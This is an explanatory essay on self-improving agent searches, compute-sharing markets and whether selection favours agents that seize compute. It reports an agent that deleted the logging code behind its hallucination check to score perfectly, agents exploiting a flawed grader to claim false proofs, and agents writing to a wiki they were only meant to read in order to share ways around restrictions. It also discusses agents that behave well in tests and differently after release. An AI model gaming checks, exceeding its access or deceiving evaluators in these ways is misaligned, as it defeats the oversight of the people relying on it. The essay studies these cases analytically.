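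However, the searches didn't have equal amounts of compute. The full system's run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the last two searches in the table cost about $10,000 each. With another $12,000, the search in which the original agent made every change might have closed part of the gap. The search that always built on the latest agent made so little progress that more money probably wouldn't have made it competitive.

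Most of the $22,000 was probably spent on tests. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and around 41 of the 80 new agents could edit code and so qualified for all 60. Those runs cost about $14,000 in total, not counting the agents that failed early or the few that attempted 200 tasks. A rule that led to the same decisions with fewer tests could therefore save much of the money.

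### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. The researchers' code added markers to the log whenever an agent used a tool, and they told the agents not to change these markers. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored higher if it used real tools throughout and never imitated a call, up to a maximum of 2.

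Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions, so the check had nothing to find and the model could go on inventing results. Agent 96 reduced the fault itself and scored 1.67, but a search that returned only its top scorer would have chosen agent 114.

H59 did the same thing some forty years earlier. In both cases a variant could alter the records that determined its score, and variants with high scores get more compute. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the markers still passed through code that the agents could edit. Lenat's solution, keeping the scoring out of the variants' reach, would have stopped this cheating, but it can't help when the score measures the wrong thing.

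Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a loop can use by how hard they are to fool, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Demonstrated gains follow roughly the same order. A designer can at least choose the score in these searches, which nobody does in natural selection.

### Why the best performer may be a poor ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that solve more tasks are also better at improving agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on finished searches by comparing the score that had guided the search for each agent with the best score any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first score only weakly predicted the second, with a correlation of 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

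Suppose one variant gains ten points by attempting each task five times and submitting the best attempt. Its children will be slower and more expensive to run, but no better at editing code. Suppose another variant gets a better editing tool, which barely changes its own score but makes every later modification easier. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 24 switched from a tool that overwrote whole files to one that replaces an exact piece of text, and many later agents built on it.

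The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which first appeared in late 2025, rates an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the share of all tests that the clade has passed:

$$\text{rating}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 24 each. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A as a parent nearly twice as often as B because A's own score is higher. The Huxley–Gödel Machine favours B because it rates each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants together, and B's clade passes 52 per cent of its tests while A's passes 43 per cent. It would be even more likely to pick B's second child, which rates 60 per cent by itself. H59 could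 not easily have exploited this kind of credit, because the search, rather than the agents, records who descends from whom.

Wang and colleagues also separated testing from reproduction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child that fails nine tasks in a row may still use up more tests while a more promising older agent waits. Their system runs one test at a time and makes each of its choices by a bandit rule:

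- To choose a parent, it uses Thompson sampling on the results of each agent's clade.
- To choose which agent to test, it uses Thompson sampling on each agent's own results.
- It creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6} \ge m$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far and $m$ the number of agents.

Under the last rule, a search has about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises from 6 to nearly 15. If every agent got 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. The system also reduces the randomness of its draws as the budget runs down, so the final tests go mostly to the strongest candidates.

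After 800 tests, the Huxley–Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Both searches started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent. The two-task difference between the best agents could easily be luck. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5 and 27.1 per cent.

The saving in machine time is more convincing. On SWE-bench, the Huxley–Gödel Machine reserved processors for 517 hours and its rival for 1,231. On Polyglot, it reserved them for 347 hours and its rival for 2,385. Since both ran the same number of tests, much of the saving presumably came from starting a new job as soon as a processor was free. These hours are for ordinary processors, so they don't measure the computing used to run the language models.

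The clade rating predicted descendants' success better than the older scores did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Both figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the third system in the comparison, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which uses each agent's own score. That system is one of the self-editing agents in the survey of 31 systems that accompanies *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

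Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. Their result relies on simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. A real search can only estimate a clade's potential from past results, and for a new agent with no descendants, the clade rating is just the agent's own score.

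### AlphaEvolve and the chips it freed

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms rather than better agents. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, shows it to a Gemini model with other earlier attempts, and asks for changes. It then scores each new program and adds the promising ones to the database.

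AlphaEvolve saves compute both when it generates programs and when it tests them. A small, fast model proposes most of the changes, and a larger one occasionally adds a better suggestion. AlphaEvolve then puts new programs through increasingly hard tests and drops those that do badly. Dropping them early matters because fully testing one candidate can take about 100 compute-hours, and a search may involve thousands of candidates.

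Google uses software called Borg to assign jobs to the machines in its data centres, and AlphaEvolve discovered a simple rule for doing this more efficiently. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute.

AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, it was slightly speeding up the training of the model it depends on. The two percentages imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even reducing its time to zero would have cut training by about 5 per cent. To keep producing gains, the search would have to move on to other parts of the process, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

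A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding what a computer's fast memory should keep, a job that had taken people months. The company gave no new total for the compute the system had saved. People at Google decide how to use the compute AlphaEvolve frees, and the published design doesn't reserve any of it for AlphaEvolve's own searches.

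### Changing the search itself

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit their own code, but not the search process that contains them or the step in which a separate model proposes each change. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that agents can also rewrite that step and work on tasks other than coding. This is closer to recursion in the strict sense, because agents can improve the procedure that produces their improvements.

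Another 2026 system, Dream-RSI, does almost the reverse. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it leaves the coding agent alone and improves the rule that decides where to search next. It builds simulations from the records of past searches, tries out different rules in them, and uses the improved rule in a real search. Zhang and colleagues had kept their own rule fixed because evolving it might take exponentially more compute. Replaying old records should take far less compute than running new searches, but it can't show how a variant that nobody built would have performed.

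Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, uses a single agent instead of a population. The agent changes its own tools while working on a task. This saves the compute needed to test rival versions, but it also removes the comparison that would show whether a change was good.

### The model stays the same

In most of these systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley–Gödel Machine, the underlying model never changes, and its abilities limit how much the systems can improve. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, but people ran the training.

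Better scores don't prove that agents became better at making improvements, as Liu and colleagues warn. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that its agents did. When improved agents made the changes, 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made all the changes. This comparison doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but it comes from a single run of each search.

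In July 2026, no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak that self-improving AI had about a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Clune has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

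If such a search also varied the model itself, each variant would require far more compute. At 45 chip-hours each, the figure for a small language model, training 80 variants would take 3,600 chip-hours before any testing. With a frontier model, a developer could train only a few variants in full and would have to choose them mostly from the results of much smaller runs.

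## Markets and other rules for sharing compute among independent agents

Someone running a search for better agents can drop a weak variant at any time. When agents with different owners share machines over a network, nobody has that power over all the agents, and each owner wants the chips for its own. The owners need a rule for allocating compute, preferably one that still works when some agents try to evade it.

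Suppose agents A, B and C have different owners and share a pool with 90 free chip-hours. Each could use all 90. An hour is worth $10 to A's owner, $6 to B's and $4 to C's. Four kinds of rule could decide who gets them:

- Under central priority, an administrator ranks the jobs and runs the most important first.
- Under fair shares, each agent gets a set proportion, here 30 chip-hours.
- In an auction, the hours go to the highest bidder, which is A.
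- Under a prize rule, the hours go to whichever agent produces the best result on some task.

The auction produces $900 of value from the pool, compared with $600 under equal shares. Central priority could match the auction, but only if the administrator knows what each job is worth, and every owner has a reason to exaggerate their job's value.

### Priorities and budgets at Ai2

Scheduling jobs by priority worked poorly even among colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). About 150 researchers share thousands of Nvidia chips, and at any moment they are asking for two to three times as many as the institute has. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, the institute used to run jobs by priority. Eventually every job that ran was labeled "high", and jobs with lower priority got no chip time. Some researchers also held on to chips by running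 jobs that did nothing, so that they would have a machine ready when they needed to fix a bug.

Ai2 then gave important projects exclusive use of some chips. Those chips sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited. The new scheduler allocates chip time instead of chips. Managers set a share for each project and researcher in advance, and the scheduler uses these budgets to choose among jobs. A researcher who uses the budget on a trivial job has less left for an important one, so researchers have less reason than before to exaggerate a job's importance.

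Ai2's managers have authority over everyone who uses the chips, but separate owners would have to agree on the shares and on who counts as one participant. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler pointed out that the simplest fair rule, an equal turn for every running program, gives a larger share to anyone who starts more programs. If A and B each run one program, each gets half the machine. If B starts eight more, B gets 90 per cent. An AI agent can copy itself very easily, so the shares have to belong to owners, and the system needs a way to stop one owner from posing as several.

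### Programs that pay rent

Miller and Drexler proposed turning the network into a market. They called this an agoric open system, after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. "Open" means that the network runs software from many owners with different goals.

The owners of the machines charge programs for processor time and storage. Each program charges its users enough to cover its costs and perhaps a profit for its author. Suppose a user pays an engineering program $5 to test a design. The program spends $1 on processor time and pays $2 to a simulation program, which spends $1.50 of it on processor time. The user's $5 has paid for all the computing and left the engineering program with $2 and the simulation program with 50 cents. If the user also owns the machines and the programs, the money circulates and serves as a record of costs.

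Prices allow trade-offs that a priority ranking can't express. In one example in *Markets and Computation*, a theorem prover and a less important fluid-flow simulation compete for the faster of two machines. The prover would run nearly as well on the slower one, while the simulation badly needs a special processor attached to the faster one. A priority rule would still give the prover the faster machine, but in a market the simulation could pay the prover to move.

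The underlying system has to guarantee that no program can read or alter another's contents, or take its resources without consent. A computer system can make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. Because accounting and negotiation use compute too, Miller and Drexler expected small programs to group into "firms" that, like human companies, rarely use prices internally.

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, worked out how to auction processor time. For each short slice of time, the job with the highest bid runs and pays the second-highest bid. A job then does best by bidding what the slice is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays. If winners paid their own bids, each job would gain by guessing what its rivals would bid.

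A simple auction of this kind could leave some jobs waiting forever. A job can't raise its bid while it isn't running, so it never runs if the price stays above its first bid. Drexler and Miller therefore had the auction raise waiting bids automatically. Each job sets how fast its bid rises, up to a maximum rate, and the auction caps opening bids.

Suppose opening bids can't exceed 10 cents and the fastest rate is 1 cent a second. A job that opens at zero and rises at that rate passes 10 cents after ten seconds. No newcomer can then get ahead of it, since newcomers open lower and rise no faster. If 30 other jobs are still ahead and each slice lasts a tenth of a second, the job runs within another three seconds, provided its account can cover the bid.

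This auction has a surprisingly simple result. Let job $i$ raise its bid by $R_i$ per slice and start again from zero each time it runs. With many bidders, Drexler and Miller found that the price settles near the sum of all these rates, and that each job gets a share of the time close to its own rate divided by the price:

$$\text{share}_i \approx \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

In this simple case, the auction works much like a fair-share rule in which money sets the shares, except that an owner can also save money and spend it when chips are cheap or the work is urgent.

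Programs pay rent for storage, and the landlord evicts any that can't pay. A program that others need only rarely can charge them a retainer to cover its rent. Eviction clears out abandoned programs, including rings of programs that refer only to each other.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) expected useful programs to gain resources under these rules. In the human economy, a good business idea earns money for the people who have it, but the idea itself can't own anything. In an agoric system, a successful program could keep its earnings, buy more processor time and run slightly altered copies of itself, while useless programs would run out of money.

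Miller and Drexler had Eurisko in mind, where a heuristic had risen to the top by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Programs in a market can't create money from nothing the way Eurisko's heuristics could create ratings. Two programs that only pay each other still owe rent, so they go broke unless someone else pays them. Miller and Drexler admitted that a market would not prevent fraud, monopolies or economic slumps. It would also not pay for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute.

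### A working market in 1992

In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) described a real market of this kind, which they had built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to sell idle time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned slices of time, typically a minute long, under the second-price rule. A large job could split into subtasks and pass money down to them, so it used more machines when prices were low and fewer when they rose.

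The system did about 90 per cent as much work as the same machines could have done without it. Each job's share of machine time also roughly matched its share of the funding. On six real machines, a new job with 70 per cent of the funding got about 60 per cent of the time. In a simulated network of 36 machines, three jobs with 62.5, 31 and 6 per cent of the funding got 68, 26 and 6 per cent of the time.

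Waldspurger and colleagues examined one machine with three bidders whose bids rose by $1, $2 and $3 per auction. The price averaged $6, the sum of the three rates, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. They concluded that it might be better to skip the auction and divide each machine directly in proportion to funding, a fair-share rule that gives nearly the same shares with a stable price and fewer messages. Their argument is strong for jobs that spend a steady income on similar machines, as these did, but weaker when some owners want to save their money for an urgent job.

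Waldspurger and colleagues didn't use Spawn to test how a market works when agents are hostile. They did not try to protect the system against forged money or deliberate cheating, and human administrators negotiated the budgets of heavy users.

### Economies of AI agents

Programs in 1992 followed simple bidding strategies, whereas today's agents can negotiate in ordinary language. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to end up trading with each other on a huge scale, whether or not anyone plans it. They call a set of markets for agents a sandbox economy. Such economies differ in whether people designed them and in how easily money and crises can pass between them and the human economy. They think the present course leads to an unplanned economy with few barriers, and would prefer that people design one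 partly insulated from the human economy.

One suggestion is a separate currency for agents. Suppose two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One could pay the other to give way, and the other could later spend the money on something its user cares about more. Research agents from different organisations could pay each other for tools and data in the same way. An owner might also be able to exchange the currency for a compute budget, under rules that keep a crisis in either the agent economy or the human economy from spreading to the other.

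Nobody has tested this design at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves discuss several dangers. Agents can trade faster than people can react, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when a stock market suddenly collapsed. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so owners might have their agents negotiate ever faster, using ever more compute. Some of that effort would help find better agreements, but much of it could be wasted, because neither side gains an advantage if both get better at bargaining.

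Asaria and colleagues' society of research agents, with its human governor, is closer to Ai2's budgets than to an agoric market.

### How a contest uses up its prize

A prize for results has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance what a job is worth. But the contestants use compute to try to win. Suppose $n$ equal contestants compete for $V$ chip-hours, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A contestant that spends $x$ while the others together spend $Y$ can expect a net gain of

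$$\frac{x}{x+Y}V - x$$

It pays to spend more until the last chip-hour adds exactly one chip-hour to expected winnings, which happens when

$$\frac{VY}{(x+Y)^2} = 1$$

Equal contestants spend the same, so $Y = (n-1)x$. Each therefore spends $V(n-1)/n^2$, and the total is

$$nx = \frac{V(n-1)}{n}$$

Two contestants together use up resources worth half the prize in competing for it, and ten use up 90 per cent. If A, B and C were equally good and competed this way for their 90 chip-hours, they would use up 60 chip-hours deciding who got them.

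The entries may be useful research, but effort is wasted if the losers only duplicate the winner's work, or if it does nothing except improve the chance of winning. Miller and Drexler give the example of a forest, where trees invest in tall trunks mainly to catch light that would otherwise reach their neighbours. Ai2 retells the story of a search company that gave dedicated machines to jobs that kept them busy, so users added infinite loops to their code. In an auction, by contrast, the winner's payment goes to the owner of the machines, who can spend it on something else.

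### Investing in the next contest

An agent that can improve itself might use part of its compute to get better at competing for more. Suppose A and B compete for 1,000 chip-hours. If they are equally good at competing, each spends 250 hours and expects a net gain of 250. If an upgrade makes each hour of A's effort count double, the same calculation gives 222 hours spent by each, and A wins two thirds of the time. A's expected net gain rises to 444 hours, and B's falls to 111.

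If the upgrade costs 100 chip-hours, the expected gains after paying for it are:

| | B does not upgrade | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| A does not upgrade | A 250, B 250 | A 111, B 344 |
| A upgrades | A 344, B 111 | A 150, B 150 |

Upgrading is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both upgrade, and each ends up with 150 chip-hours instead of 250. Together they have used 700 chip-hours to compete for 1,000, and they face the same choice at the next possible upgrade. If B doesn't have enough chip-hours to upgrade, A gains more in every round and can more easily make the upgrade after that.

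A second-price auction removes much of the reward for learning to bid better, because an agent needs no special skill to make its best bid. An agent could still win more often by learning to do more valuable work with each chip-hour, since its owner could then afford to bid more. This kind of self-improvement also benefits the agent's customers. A prize can reward it too, but only if the judge can recognise valuable work.

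### A simulated mathematics conference

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises the Google DeepMind paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. In the experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems as if at a research conference. They all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could message each other. When an automatic grader accepted a proof, the problem left the pool and the proof went into a library that every agent could read. The agents' instructions forbade cheating.

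In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let it claim credit for false proofs. The trick spread through the library and later through messages, and within another 27 minutes the group had claimed credit for all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more used it after first holding back. Twenty-four refused and protested, and the other 62 never noticed.

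Honest agents could spend a long time on a proof only to see a cheat claim the problem first with a fraction of the effort. This is one reason the five gave in. The 24 objectors outnumbered the 14 cheats, but they had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof or penalise anyone. Some sent reports to the organisers through a channel nobody was monitoring.

If this credit had paid for compute, the cheats could have taken nearly half of it in under half an hour. Miller and Drexler's fixed supply of money would not have prevented that, because it stops programs from enriching each other, and here the false rewards came from a grader outside the group. This was a single case study with one model, so the proportions could be very different elsewhere. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to grade automatically, so prizes for work that is harder to check would probably be more vulnerable.

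### Budgets, collusion and wealth

An auction doesn't determine who gets the money to bid with. *Markets and Computation* describes an early auction of time on a shared computer in which users bid with tokens, and higher-priority users received more of them. In Spawn and at Ai2, people also set the budgets. All three systems still set priorities centrally, but for users and projects instead of single jobs. This is an improvement because a manager can judge the importance of a few projects better than that of thousands of jobs. Agents that earn real money from customers don't need a manager to fund them, but their shares of compute then depend on what customers and owners can pay.

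Bidders can also cheat the seller by working together. In the example of the 90 chip-hours, A pays $6 an hour because that is what B bids. If A gives B $1 an hour to stay out, the price falls to C's bid of $4. A and B each gain $1 an hour, and the seller loses $2. Drexler and Miller found a similar problem with shared storage. If three clients split the $30 rent on a stored program equally, each pays $10. If two of them go through a middleman that counts as a single client, they pay only $7.50 each, and the third pays $15. Drexler and Miller proposed charging later users of the program a surcharge that would go to those who had paid its rent.

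Agents may find their own channels for such deals. Clark also reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Fair shares leave less room for collusion on price, though an owner can still try to pose as several owners.

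Wealth tends to accumulate in a market where agents keep what they earn. Miller and Drexler wanted this, since it directs compute towards programs that people find useful, but they had no remedy for a program that becomes a monopoly. A pool could instead give every owner a new budget each month and cancel any unspent balance. This would keep owners from building up large reserves, but it would weaken the reward for useful work and prevent owners from saving for an urgent job.

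Some valuable work would lose any auction. Suppose C wants chip-hours to check the network's software for security flaws, and each hour of checking is worth $4 to each of the three owners. The total value is $12 an hour, more than A's job is worth. But C's owner would bid only $4, and the other two would rather let somebody else pay. Equal shares would provide 30 hours for checking, and an administrator who understood its value could allocate all 90.

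Even researchers can't put a price on the results of early research. Ai2 argues that nobody can accurately forecast how much chip time such projects will need, because that would require knowing how the experiments turn out. Its leaders can still judge in advance how much chip time each line of research deserves. A pool with several owners could reserve some hours for early research and auction the rest, but the owners would have to agree on how many to reserve.

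## Whether competition selects for agents that seize compute

There are two arguments that agents will try to take more than their share of chips, which would make rules for sharing them harder to maintain. The reasoning argument is that a capable agent with almost any goal will see that more compute would help. The selection argument is that if agents copy themselves and compete for chips, those that are good at getting chips will become common, even if none of them has worked out why chips are useful. People often treat the two as one argument, but they rest on different assumptions.

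### Compute as a means to almost any goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals looked harmless. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources. With more compute, for example, an agent could think faster, run longer or keep backups of itself.

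Even a modest goal may not limit an agent's demand for compute. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

Taking chips usually does have a cost. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing its task with the chips it has, and a 90 per cent chance with twice as many. If it takes the extra chips without permission, its owner will notice and shut it down with probability $c$. Taking them improves its chances only if

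$$0.9\,(1-c) > 0.8$$

which means that $c$ has to be below about 11 per cent. If the agent can simply ask for the chips or rent them, it has even less reason to take them. The reasoning argument is therefore much better at showing that agents will want compute than that they will seize it.

Bostrom himself thought the argument was strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that competes with others of similar power may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, or that others have already taken everything within reach. He wrote that nobody fully understood how such rivalry would change the conclusion.

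Others doubt the thesis more generally. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more options open later. Spare chips do that, so his conclusion about resources seems to depend on whether the model lets the agent use its current resources in later decisions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds the whole argument "weak and speculative", but in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he takes natural selection more seriously because it has already produced selfish and aggressive creatures.

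### Selection on a fixed stock of chips

Selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, their successors tend to resemble them, and some kinds leave more successors than others. A particular trait spreads by selection only if it helps cause the extra successors. The individuals do not have to be alive or want anything.

In a simple hypothetical case, 10,000 chips each run one copy of an agent, and 100 of those copies are a variant that is slightly better at getting chips. In every round, the variant tries to expand 1.3-fold and the rest 1.2-fold. After one round they would need 130 and 11,880 chips, but only 10,000 exist, so both groups shrink by the same proportion. The variant ends up with 108 chips and the rest with 9,892.

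If $p_n$ is the variant's share after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\left(\frac{1.3}{1.2}\right)^{n}$$

The variant has half the chips when the last factor reaches 99, which takes about 58 rounds:

| Round | Variant's share of the chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 58 | 51% |
| 80 | 86% |
| 115 | 99% |

An observer would hardly notice any change in the first 20 rounds. The variant reaches a majority in two months if a round takes a day, or in almost five years if a round takes a month. The other agents could be excellent at their jobs throughout. Their share shrinks only because they expand a little more slowly when chips are scarce.

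The variant's advantage is also easy to cancel. If a share $m$ of its new copies lose the trait or get deleted in each round, the variant spreads from a low level only if $1.3(1-m) > 1.2$. An owner who deletes 8 per cent of the new copies in every round can stop the spread.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves a general version of the takeover result. In its model, AIs design their own successors, and an AI's fitness is the amount of compute that people allocate to its descendants. The outcome depends on the long-run growth of a whole line of descent, much as in the clade ratings of the Huxley–Gödel Machine. For example, a line that alternately grows 1.6-fold and shrinks to 0.9 of its size has an average factor of 1.25 per round. But it grows only 1.44-fold over two rounds, or 1.2-fold per round, so it loses to a line that grows 1.22-fold every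 round.

### Tierra

In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described an experiment in which programs with no goals evolved to take each other's processor time. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer filled with short programs that copied themselves. He wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing except reproduce. A scheduler gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. When memory filled up, another routine deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made many errors. Random changes to the instructions made the programs differ from one another.

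Parasites soon appeared. Some were only 45 instructions long because they had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They reproduced faster than their hosts because they had less to copy, but they could not spread far without hosts. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's code, the program took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself.

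Which programs evolved depended on how Ray allocated processor time. When every program got the same slice, short programs had an advantage because they could copy themselves sooner, and one lineage shrank to 22 instructions. That advantage disappeared when longer programs got proportionately longer slices.

Later in the 1990s Ray ran Tierra on a network of real computers. Programs could read data about conditions on other machines and move to one with more spare processor time. He hoped this more varied environment would produce an explosion of complexity like the one in the Cambrian period, but it didn't. In both versions the programs could run only inside the simulated computer, so they could not spread to other software.

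Tierra shows that theft of compute can evolve without intelligence if success depends only on copying. Ray deliberately designed it that way, with free copying and no customers. A modern AI agent needs expensive chips, and somebody usually pays for them because the agent does useful work.

### Hanson's copied minds

Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and book *The Age of Em* (2016) consider what would happen to wages if people could copy human minds into computers. If a copied programmer earns $5 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, making another copy is profitable. Each new copy lowers pay a little, and copying continues until pay is close to $1 an hour. Minds that refuse to make copies, or won't work for so little, become a tiny minority.

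This assumes that the supply of computers can grow. If the number of chips is fixed, the minds bid against each other for them, the rent rises towards $5 instead, and the gains go to whoever owns the chips. In both cases the copies end up with almost nothing to spare.

This kind of competition favours minds that do more work per chip-hour, which is good for customers. It also makes cheating very profitable, because when everyone else only just covers the rent, a mind that avoids paying half of it can expand while its honest rivals can't. Whether Hanson's market rewards efficiency or theft therefore depends on how secure the chips are.

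### Hendrycks's case against relying on good intentions

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the selection argument to commercial AI. The case that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes has five premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt, copy or imitate what already works.
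3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between armed forces will make this selection strong, and AI generations may be very short.
5. Selection usually favours selfish agents, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish towards people, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

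To support the fifth premise, he compares a company's agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can break the law when that is occasionally more profitable. An agent that is inconvenient to switch off will also tend to last longer. An agent with more resources and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

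Selection favours getting compute only if the compute leads to more copies of the agent. Hendrycks doesn't claim that it favours endless accumulation. An agent that hoards power may spread less than one that gives some of its resources to its offspring, and an agent obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

His definition of selfishness is too broad, however. It includes any software that puts people out of work, whatever the software was designed to do, so a combine harvester would also count as selfish. Premise 5 is much easier to defend under this definition than as a claim that agents will deceive their owners or steal chips, but selection is a reason to expect seizures of compute only if the narrower claim is true.

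### Developers choose which models survive

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the most thorough reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. They do not claim that human control makes AI safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

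Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that developers also compete, so they choose whatever keeps them in business. If one company rejects a profitable but unscrupulous agent, another may sell it. He therefore sees little difference between natural selection and the choices developers make under pressure. That pressure may be especially strong in a race between companies.

Boudry and Friederich answer that customers have preferences, so competition for them isn't blind selection. They compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and argue that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines. Their argument works best when the customer suffers the damage. A customer who pays for an agent's chip-hours will object if the agent wastes them, but may not mind, or even know, if it works faster by taking someone else's idle chips. Hendrycks has the better argument about harm that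 falls on outsiders in this way, unless the chips' owners or a regulator can penalize it.

Developers also can't remove a trait they don't detect. Hendrycks points out that an agent might behave well in tests and differently after release. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent must be selfish before it has any reason to hide its selfishness, so the argument is close to circular.

Harris's model suggests a way out of the circle. If an agent's real usefulness gives it 1.2-fold growth and an accidental habit, such as sounding overconfident, persuades evaluators to give it another 0.1, it will take over in 58 rounds, like the variant in the example, without having planned to deceive anyone. Harris proves that if capability and deception add to fitness separately, selection increases both, under conditions that include deception carrying no penalty and evaluators never learning. Boudry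 and Friederich think designers would probably respond if a population became slightly more selfish generation after generation.

Harris suggests allocating compute by objective, automated tests, since these don't reward fooling people. Such tests can still reward gaming the test, as the automatic grader did at Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference.

### Copies that cooperate

Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers that training sets. This might make them less likely to fight over chips. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative when

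$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ the benefit to the relative and $r$ how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so giving up ten chip-hours would be worthwhile only if the sibling gained more than twenty. For exact copies $r$ is 1, and any gain above ten is enough.

Hendrycks accepts that AIs might cooperate with their relatives, but that reason for cooperating would not extend to people. Copies of an AI that never competed with each other could be better at taking chips from everyone else, like the cartel of copied experts that Shulman described.

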